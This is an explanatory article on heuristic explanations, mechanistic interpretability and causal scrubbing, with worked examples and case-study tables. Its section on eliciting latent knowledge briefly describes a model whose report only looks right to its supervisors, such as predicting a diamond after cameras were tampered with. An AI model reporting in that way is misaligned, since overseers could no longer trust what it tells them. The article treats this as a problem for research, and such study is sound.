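# Heuristic Explanations, Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Scrubbing

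## What the two research programs mean by an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network acquires its abilities through many small automatic adjustments to its numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure it ends up with. Its developers can read every number and still not know why it answers as it does. Interpretability researchers try to recover the procedure in a form that people can follow. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) say that the field provides intelligible algorithms that simplify an opaque model while staying faithful to it.

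The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organization, studies the same objects. Its researchers want explanations in a formal language that an algorithm could use to predict what the network will do, and they care little whether a person could follow them. Some interpretability researchers have also tried to make their claims exact enough for a mechanical test, which brings the two programs closer together.

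### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network is a function from input numbers to output numbers. In a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest designs, the network multiplies its list of inputs by a table of weights, sets every negative result to zero, multiplies the new list by a second table, and repeats this until the last layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, one for each unit (or "neuron") in each layer, are called activations, and they depend on the input. An input distribution, such as photographs from a dataset or strings of n random bits, specifies which inputs the network receives and how often. A network can do well on one distribution and badly on another, so an explanation of its behaviour has to name the distribution it covers.

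A circuit is a set of network components and connections that is claimed to carry out one identifiable computation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* credits Olah and colleagues with introducing the concept in 2020, and *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a June 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center, reuses one of their simple examples. An image-recognition network has a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer and another in a later layer. Twenty-five weights connect the two, one for each position in a five-by-five patch of the image. The later neuron multiplies the early detector's activation at each position by the weight for that position and adds up the results. If the large positive weights lie along an arc, the sum is large when the early detector is active all along that arc, which happens when the picture contains a longer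 curve of the right shape.

This account is incomplete, because the later neuron also receives activations from many other early neurons. One of them might be an "anti-early curve detector", which is active on the same curves but has weights of the opposite sign, so it would cancel the first neuron's contribution. A proof that the later neuron responds to curves would have to rule this out. People who analyze circuits usually don't rule it out; they assume that no such neuron exists unless someone points one out. ARC thinks this assumption is reasonable, and regards this kind of circuit analysis as an informal version of the reasoning it wants to formalize.

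Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, approached the same problem experimentally. It treats an interpretation as a hypothesis, a precise claim about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each computes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out to score such hypotheses numerically. Their method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not matter, then measures how much the behaviour changes. A hidden anti-detector should cause a change that the hypothesis does not predict.

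### A behaviour as an average

To score an explanation or compute with it, researchers need to express the network's behaviour as a number. They choose a function f(x) that scores what the network does on an input x, and take its average over the input distribution, written E[f(x)]. If f(x) is 1 when the network answers correctly and 0 when it does not, E[f(x)] is the network's accuracy. If f(x) is 1 when the output is dangerous and 0 otherwise, E[f(x)] is the probability of a dangerous output. Averages can also describe relations between parts of the network, since the correlation between two activations X and Y depends on the average of their product, E[XY]. However, an explanation of an average may not explain individual outputs, so an account of why a network is right 97% of the time may not explain why it got a particular photograph wrong.

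For a network M that reads n-bit strings, all equally likely, the exact average output is the sum of M(x) over all 2^n strings, divided by 2^n. Computing it takes 1,024 runs when n = 10 and about 10^30 when n = 100, which is more than any computer will finish. So people estimate the average or prove a bound on it, and the methods differ in the assumptions they allow about inputs that nobody has run.

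### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument, or heuristic explanation, is a formal argument that gives a best guess about a quantity, without proving it, by assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, if we treat the decimal digits of π as uniformly random, our best guess is that 1/10 of them are zeros. The digits are fixed, and treating them as random only means that no known pattern favours one digit over another. ARC's 2024 post lists the underlying mathematical question among those where a proof seems out of reach, yet hardly anyone hesitates over the answer. Heuristic arguments are also defeasible, meaning open to revision. If somebody found a pattern that made zeros scarce, the guess of 1/10 would have to change, even though no step of the original reasoning was a mistake.

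Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, locate the engine of such arguments in one default rule. Given estimates of E[X] and E[Y], and no information about how X and Y are related, take

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

An AND gate illustrates the rule. It outputs 1 only when both its inputs, X and Y, are 1, so its output is the product XY. If each input is 1 half the time, the default estimate for the output is 1/4. If someone then notices from the earlier wiring that Y is always a copy of X, the estimate rises to 1/2. If Y were always the negation of X instead, the estimate would fall to 0.

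Their main worked example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, the expected number of twin pairs up to N is about N/(ln N)². This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. Christiano and colleagues attribute this kind of discrepancy to chance, and worry more about what happens when the same argument is applied to pairs x and x + 1. The argument again gives N/(ln N)², and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for structure that nobody has noticed yet, and this is the standing risk in everything ARC builds on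 such arguments.

Evenness also affects the estimate for twin primes, but here it raises the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate, and the known corrections together raise it by about 30%. Someone who considered only evenness would therefore move from N/(ln N)² to 2N/(ln N)², which is further from the corrected figure of 1.32N/(ln N)². Christiano and colleagues accept that, in general, a valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse.

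The same reasoning applies to computations. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure with a 256-bit output. We can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros without running the function. We start with random input bits and work out the probabilities step by step, treating the inputs to each elementary operation as independent. Essentially every intermediate value comes out uniformly random, so each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a given input yields all zeros with probability 2^-256. If the outputs for the 2^256 possible inputs are also independent, the chance that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A neural network is also a long chain of elementary operations, and ARC's simplest estimates for networks use the same step-by-step method. Mean propagation carries averages forward from layer to layer. Covariance propagation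 also tracks how pairs of activations vary together, modelling each layer as a multivariate normal distribution.

The 2022 paper calls for a program to judge such arguments, a "heuristic estimator". A proof checker either accepts a proof or gives no verdict, but a heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a number, even when the set is empty. It has to accept a set because no single argument is decisive. One person may find a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it, and the program must combine them. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up as averages do, be consistent with proofs, and not change in response to irrelevant arguments, and it should apply the product rule by default. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. The phrase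 "heuristic argument" therefore began as the name of a research goal, and the informal examples are still the clearest guide to what it means.

### Deduction and sampling

This differs from the usual way of finding out how a network behaves, which is to run it on a random sample of inputs and average the outputs. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference with a counterintuitive example. A network M reads n-bit strings. The only explanation available is a mean-propagation argument, which predicts an average output of 0, and we know nothing else about the network's structure. If M then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the network's weights without assuming that unseen inputs behave like sampled ones, should be 100/2^n. The hundred known inputs contribute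 1 each, the others keep their default of 0, and the total is divided by 2^n. For n = 20, this is about 0.0001.

If the hundred inputs were drawn at random, the second number is almost certainly a worse guess about M than the first. If M gave some other output on even 5% of strings, a hundred 1s in a row would occur less than 1% of the time. ARC does not dispute the power of sampling, but objects that sampling shows that the output tends to be 1 without explaining why. If M does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, and an estimator that receives the explanation may return 1. Until then, the estimator has to treat the hundred results as isolated facts.

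Such persistence is useful for estimating the probability of rare events. *Competing with sampling* describes a second program that inspects a model's outputs and flags one as catastrophic when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model's structure shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating that probability by sampling whole catastrophes would take around 10^18 runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This shortcut depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions shared a single hidden cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC needs an explanation to capture the kind of structure that would expose such a cause.

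ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The 2025 post gives a rule of thumb, that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, but notes that this is not quite right. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview of one researcher's views, comes closer with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. With no reason to favour either sign, the starting estimate is 0. After checking m of the numbers, a sampler divides their total score by m, while a mechanistic estimator divides it by 2^30 because it still counts every unchecked number as 0. The m numbers may even be chosen at random. A mechanistic method can therefore run a computation on examples, but it cannot extrapolate from checked cases to unchecked ones. The same restriction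 applies to a network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on a hundred sampled inputs, that does not, by this standard, show that they are correlated in general. Much everyday interpretability evidence is of this kind.

Mechanistic estimation already outperforms sampling on multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of these networks without running them on any input, using a more refined method related to covariance propagation. In theory, the paper's best algorithm is faster than sampling at the same accuracy by a factor equal to the number of neurons per layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Random networks are the easy case because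 they have no learned structure to explain. In a trained network, particular patterns that the method ignores can become important, and the researchers expect to need extra "advice" specifying which of them the algorithm should follow. They do not yet have a procedure for producing this advice.

### Why ARC wants explanations

ARC originally wanted explanations to help with a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it has inferred when a report that merely looks right to its human supervisors would earn the same approval. In ARC's standard example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras, and the two predictions can be identical. If researchers had an explanation of why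 the model predicts a diamond in ordinary cases, they could check whether it also covers a new case, and treat a prediction that arises in some other way as a warning. Nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining behaviour at all. For this use, an explanation must cover the whole behaviour, because whatever a summary leaves out may include the thief's method. ARC accepts that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person. Interpretability researchers mostly accept a partial explanation in exchange for one that a human can understand.

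### From 2022 to 2026

Both formal proposals appeared in late 2022, ARC's paper on the presumption of independence in November and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* at around the same time. *Causal Scrubbing* included tests on a small language model and on a model that checks whether brackets balance. In June 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which used an understanding of a very small network to shorten proofs about its accuracy. ARC had supported the work, though it considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. *Compact Proofs* ends by suggesting that heuristic guarantees for the typical case might replace worst-case ones.

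In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same compute. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a suitable explanation always makes this possible. The result on random networks followed in 2026. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and the first author of the 2022 paper, returned as executive director that year after working on AI safety in government. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

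## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network

Interpretability researchers often check their explanations by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect on its performance. Performance should fall if the part is important and stay the same if it is irrelevant. Before causal scrubbing, researchers designed these checks separately for each result, and readers had to understand both the network and the explanation to judge whether the checks were good. Chan and colleagues wanted a program to derive the test from the hypothesis and return a single score for the whole explanation.

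### The two graphs

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries the result of one operation into another. The experimenter draws the network as a graph G that includes the correct answer and the scoring rule, so its last node outputs f(x), the number whose average needs explaining. The inputs x come from a dataset D. The proposed explanation is a second, usually smaller graph, I, whose nodes compute simple features of the input. A mapping c pairs each node of I with a different node of G and preserves arrows, so if one feature feeds into another in I, the matching nodes of G must have the same connection. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner in I is unimportant for the behaviour.

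The experimenter may redraw G in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input. If a theory predicts that an activation a should equal b, the experimenter can write a as b + (a − b) and map only b to the interpretation. The error, a − b, then counts as unimportant, and the test shows how much the behaviour depends on it.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that reads three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and gives a true-or-false answer, which the scoring rule compares with a label y. Nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D combines their outputs. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether z₁ > 3, B computes whether z₂ > 3, and D computes whether at least one of these is true. The interpretation has no counterpart for C, for the arrows that carry z₂ and z₃ into A, or for the arrows that carry z₁ and z₃ into B.

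The test relies only on the claim that A's activations on all inputs with z₁ > 3 are interchangeable as far as the behaviour is concerned, and likewise its activations on all other inputs. The mapping does not specify which activation A produces when z₁ > 3, so it could be 0, 7 or a long list of numbers. If the claim is true, the inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) may exchange their activations at A, because both have z₁ > 3. They may also exchange them at D, because at least one of the two conditions holds for each input. They may not exchange them at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

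### Resampling from the output backwards

The algorithm simultaneously makes all the exchanges that the hypothesis permits. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each important node, it draws a random input from D that has the right value of the hypothesised feature, and continues upstream with this new input. For unimportant nodes, it draws any input.

Suppose that the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). The scoring rule will use its label, True. The first important node is D, whose feature is true for the reference input, so the algorithm draws another input for which it is true, say (8, 0, 4, True). To compute D it now needs activations for A, B and C:

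- For A, the new input has z₁ = 8, which is greater than 3. The algorithm draws another input with z₁ > 3, say one that begins (9, 1, 2). Only the 9 matters to A according to the hypothesis, so the other two numbers come from a further random input, say 6 and 0. A therefore runs on (9, 6, 0).
- For B, the new input has z₂ = 0, which is not greater than 3. The algorithm draws an input with a z₂ of 3 or less, say (2, 3, 9), keeps the 3, and takes the other numbers from a random input. B might run on (7, 3, 8).
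- C is unimportant, so it runs on an unrelated input, say (1, 7, 5).

D then combines three activations that come from different inputs, and the scoring rule compares the result with True. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation still indicates "yes", B's indicates "no", and D still gives the right answer. If D needed information that C carried, C's activation would often conflict with the label, and the score would get worse.

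B's feature has changed, since z₂ was 6 in the reference input and B now runs on an input where z₂ is 3. This is allowed because each drawn input has to agree only with the input chosen one step closer to the output. D's answer had to stay the same, and one large number is enough for that.

When several unimportant nodes feed into the same important node, they share one random input. Otherwise the result would depend on how finely the experimenter had drawn the graph, such as whether a layer appeared as one node or eight. Chan and colleagues prove that the full set of inputs is as random as possible while still giving every node of the interpretation the same combinations of feature values, with the same frequencies, as an ordinary run. Apart from the relations in the hypothesis, the draws are independent, which resembles ARC's presumption of independence.

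Repeating the procedure many times and averaging f gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed. The hypothesis passes if this is close to the ordinary average, E[f(x)]. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a post about cases where the method fails, describes causal scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction of the hypothesis. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

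### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Simpler methods disable part of a network by setting its activations to 0 (zero ablation) or to their average over the dataset (mean ablation). Redwood Research argues that both test the wrong claim. Calling a part unimportant usually means that its activations hold no information about the current input that the task requires. The rest of the network may still depend on those activations having their usual range and variety. Resampling ablation preserves that range and variety and breaks only the link with the current input.

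Zero and mean ablation can also put the network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. If a module's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle, where the network's behavior is an accident of training. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that estimates some quantity and happens to give larger estimates when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then improve the score on data where the network's estimates are usually too low and worsen it where they are usually too high, although the module is irrelevant in both cases.

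In another of their examples, a network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but a backup module, M3, takes over when M2 outputs 0. If M2's mean output is 0, zero ablation and mean ablation both set its output to 0, so M3 takes over and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling instead gives the network a plausible but wrong output from M2, and performance drops.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in the language model GPT-2, adds random noise and then restores the original activations a few at a time to find a path that carries the fact. Noise also takes a network outside its usual range, and may do nothing if it is small compared with the activations. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compared noise with resampling on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100.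 GPT-2 continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of either of two attention heads lowered this, to 82.5% for one and 83.9% for the other. Giving the same heads the prompt with a different number had practically no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that these heads help to detect that N is a number, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves.

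Swapping activations between similar inputs lets an experimenter ask a narrow question, but it can also hide part of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an OpenAI study of language models in which most weights are zero, describes a task in which a model has to complete a line of code. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

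The OpenAI researchers chose mean ablation partly because resampling the irrelevant nodes was a much harder test to pass in their early experiments. They also argue that pushing a network outside its usual range should harm performance much more often than help it, so mean ablation will rarely make a circuit look better than it is. They also disabled the circuits and confirmed that performance collapsed. They think this makes a hidden dependence like the one on M2 less likely but does not rule it out.

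### The percentage of loss recovered

In Redwood's experiments, f is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0, and a confident mistake has a very large one. To compare hypotheses, Chan and colleagues place the scrubbed loss on a scale between two others:

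% loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_randomized) / (E_model − E_randomized) × 100%.

E_model is the loss of the untouched network. E_randomized is its loss after the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs, which makes the network's outputs unrelated to the answers. The trivial hypothesis that everything in the network matters scores 100%, because no exchange it allows can change the output, and the equally trivial hypothesis that nothing matters scores 0%. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis is also specific, which the formula does not measure. Scores can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they are not true fractions.

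The choice of baseline can make a weak explanation look good. A network that is confident and nearly always right has a very low loss on the real answers and a very high one on shuffled answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that when the gap is this large, even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%. They suggest using as the baseline the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each answer is.

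### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's first case study was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and classifies it as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that gather information from other positions in the text. "Head 2.1" means head 1 of layer 2, counting both from zero. About 26% of the random strings in the experiment were balanced, and the model classified 99.99% of all the strings correctly.

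A string of parentheses is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. The horizon test requires that the open ones never outnumber the closed ones when the string is read from right to left. The string ")(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test. Based on earlier, informal work on this model, the researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 sent the result of the count test to the final classifier, and that head 2.1 sent the result of the horizon test.

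To test this, the algorithm picks a reference string and keeps only its label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on a separate string that has the same result as the reference string on the count test. Head 2.1 runs on a string that has the same result on the horizon test, and everything else runs on a random string. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When the researchers changed the count test to also require that the string begin with an open parenthesis, the score rose to 93%. They could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The wrong version still scored well because most strings get the same result from both versions of the count test.

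One of the next hypotheses about how the heads obtain their information was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use the proportion of open parentheses in the string, which head 0.0 computes and stores along a single direction in its output. This hypothesis recovered 88%. But a similar test in which head 0.0 ran on a completely random string still recovered 84%, so the claim about head 0.0 accounts for only a few percentage points.

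Another hypothesis traced the horizon test back to the individual positions in the string, with a new input drawn for each. The score fell to 77%. Head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if there is a sign of imbalance at any position, and with up to 40 draws, at least one usually contained such a sign for reasons outside the hypothesis. The researchers then noticed that head 0.0 also takes in a little information from earlier positions, and correcting its proportions for this raised the score to 84%. The final hypothesis combined the explanations of all three heads. Testing it mixed activations from up to 51 strings in one run, and the score was 72%.

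| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Count test in heads 1.0 and 2.0, horizon test in head 2.1 | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the string must also start with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| With the source of the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| With the source of the horizon test, by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
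| Same, with corrected proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sources together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

These scores depend heavily on the baseline. A predictor that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% on Redwood's scale and well above the final hypothesis. If this constant guess were the zero point, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest, the best score would fall from 93% to about 48%, the first score would fall from 88% to about 9%, and the final score would be negative.

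The final hypothesis still captures part of what the model does, but "72% recovered" overstates how much. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The scrubbed model's loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong. Assigning 82% probability to whichever answer it gave would produce a loss of about 0.47, which is lower than the constant guess's loss.

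### Induction heads in a small language model

The second case study, which *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes in full, concerned a behaviour that researchers thought they understood. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", a language model will predict "ley". Continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before is called induction, and the attention heads that do this are called induction heads. Redwood's model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no other processing layers. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, behaved like induction heads.

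An attention head forms a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token (a piece of a word) with the token before it. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key at "ley", which means "comes after urs", so the head copies "ley". The query and the value should therefore each depend only on the token at their own position, and the key only on the first-layer head's output.

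The researchers tested the account on web text, at tokens where induction is often useful. This time the zero point was the loss when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text, which was 0.213. The untouched model had a loss of 0.160. The percentages below are shares of the gap of 0.053 between these losses, so they cannot be compared with those for the parenthesis checker.

| Hypothesis | Value | Key | Query | All together |
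|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

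The standard account recovered only 35%, although each of its parts recovered more when tested alone. Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads, whose guesses at the result were roughly in the right range. Specialists already knew that the standard account was incomplete, and the test measured how incomplete it was.

Most of the improvement came from letting more information through. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, and the induction heads use the result. The induction heads also match sequences of several tokens, so a longer repetition produces a stronger match. Leaving four first-layer heads intact brought the score to 91% but didn't explain what they do. The researchers then found that three of them mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending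 to the current token. Adding this to the hypothesis lowered the score to 86% but made the explanation more informative. The last refinement covers places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark or the word "a".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction in a model of the same design, with the same two heads, and used a stricter score. They averaged the absolute change in loss over all tokens, so that decreases could not cancel out increases. The proportion explained is 1 − AUE/ATE, where AUE is this average for the hypothesis being tested and ATE is the average for a hypothesis that treats every path as unimportant. The simple account scored 28.2%, and their refinements raised this to 73.5%.

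One passage shows why cancellation matters. It mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The altered model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". In an ordinary average, this would count in the hypothesis's favour, although the altered model has failed to reproduce the original's behaviour. By looking at individual tokens, the researchers also found that head 1.5, besides doing induction, raises the probability of words that have already appeared, whatever came before them.

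### Use since 2022, and cheaper tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check an explanation causally. The other is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter changes an important activation and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Resampling seems to have spread further than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. OpenAI's researchers drew heavily on causal scrubbing in 2025, but reported that their circuits do not fully pass it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an AI agent to test its own hypotheses, and suggests activation patching,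 mean ablation and interchange interventions.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that there had been little follow-up. He suspected that people found the method annoying to implement and had little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations really were unimpressive, and the results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter had applied the method to published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they held up quite well.

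Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. The hypothesis specifies only which paths through the network matter, not what the nodes on them compute. Each run needs only two inputs, one for the important paths and one for the rest. A good score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but they may not be the whole mechanism. For example, if a network decides by a majority vote among identical components, any list that includes the paths through most of them will get a perfect score.

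Many studies use even simpler scores. They keep a proposed circuit intact, ablate everything else, and compare the circuit's performance with the full model's. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) divides the circuit's accuracy by the model's and accepts anything above 0.9. A circuit can match the model's accuracy while making different mistakes, and a faithfulness score detects this by comparing the two on each input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

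*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the single score with three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random input. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still related to the full model's. The minimality test adds random, presumably useless connections to the circuit and checks whether every original connection matters more than these do. Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, one for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two failed all three. They were still far from random selections of components, and the researchers also offer less strict tests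 that compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) continues this statistical work with tests designed to stay valid however often an experimenter checks the results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) finds in GPT-2 that ablating one attention head, by setting it to zero, is not enough to show whether the head is responsible for a behavior, whether or not performance drops. Many researchers still treat any drop as proof. An experimenter also has to verify that the code ablates the intended head, choose a measure that still has room to fall, and show that the effect is larger than that of ablating comparable heads, on data not used to choose the head.

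## Whether causal scrubbing is itself a heuristic argument

Redwood Research says that ARC's work on heuristic explanations strongly influenced causal scrubbing, and describes the method as a form of defeasible reasoning. This suggests reading the scrubbed average as the best guess about E[f(x)] for someone who knows only the relations in the hypothesis and treats everything else as independent. Buck Shlegeris later explained the score in nearly the same way, as how good the model would be if it relied only on the correlations in the input that the explanation names.

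### The scrubbed average as a best guess

An AND gate whose second input Y always copies its first input X shows how closely causal scrubbing matches a heuristic argument. Node A computes X and node B computes Y from the same input, and the true average output is 1/2. Suppose the interpretation has a node for A and a node for B but attaches no informative feature to either, so all inputs count as equivalent. The algorithm then draws a separate input for each node, and the scrubbed average is E[X] · E[Y] = 1/4, which is exactly ARC's product rule. Now suppose the feature at A is the value of X and the feature at B is the value of Y. Both draws must agree with the same reference input, which preserves the relation between X and Y and raises the average to 1/2. The more detailed hypothesis therefore revises the first estimate, as a new heuristic argument should.

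The match fails if the experimenter leaves A and B out of the interpretation. The algorithm then treats them as unimportant nodes that feed the same operation, and runs both on one random input. The scrubbed average is 1/2, although nobody has pointed out that Y copies X. An estimator that followed ARC's rule would still return 1/4. Causal scrubbing presumes independence only where it draws separate inputs, and elsewhere it keeps the network's own correlations, even if the interpretation doesn't mention them.

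### Running the network instead of deducing

A more serious problem with this reading is that causal scrubbing gets its numbers by running the real network on sampled inputs, rather than deducing them from the weights. Under the hypothesis that everything matters, it becomes ordinary random sampling. In ARC's example, where a hundred random inputs all give an output of 1, it would return 1 rather than 100/2^n.

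The interpretation doesn't compute the estimate either. Geiger and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses the high-level model only to choose inputs that share a feature value. In the AND gate, the hypothesis determines which draws have to agree, and the network supplies the values of X and Y. In the kind of argument ARC wants, the claim that Y copies X would have to be stated in a form that an estimator could use to work out the answer.

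Unlike a deduction, scrubbing also depends on the dataset. It can only exchange inputs that are in the dataset and whose feature values are exactly equal. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the algorithm has nothing to exchange it with. Continuous features, such as proportions, raise a similar problem because inputs with nearly equal values can't be exchanged. Redwood's researchers experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, but left several conceptual problems open.

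The purposes also differ. ARC wants estimates that sampling cannot supply, whereas causal scrubbing compares its result with the ordinary average E[f(x)], and estimating that average by sampling takes less compute than scrubbing. Causal scrubbing is better described as an experiment that uses the presumption of independence to decide what to randomize.

### False hypotheses that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and four co-authors tested the method on small hand-built computations whose correct explanations they knew, and it often worked well. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested all 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss was higher for orders further from the real one.

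The simplest example given of a failure uses two-bit inputs. The task is XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ, but the network always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomizes the first.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
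| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, so a completely wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scrubbing made the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, and the changes cancelled. This network does no better than guessing, but the changes can also cancel in a better one. In a second example from *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a network adds up a list that ends in either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. After scrubbing, the error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.

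Both figures are exactly right as estimates of the average, but a correct estimate doesn't show that the hypothesis behind it is true. Scheurer and his co-authors recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which exposes both errors. A commenter on their post objected that this can be too strict. If part of a network's output is random interference, researchers who want to know why the network does well on average may not need to explain each fluctuation.

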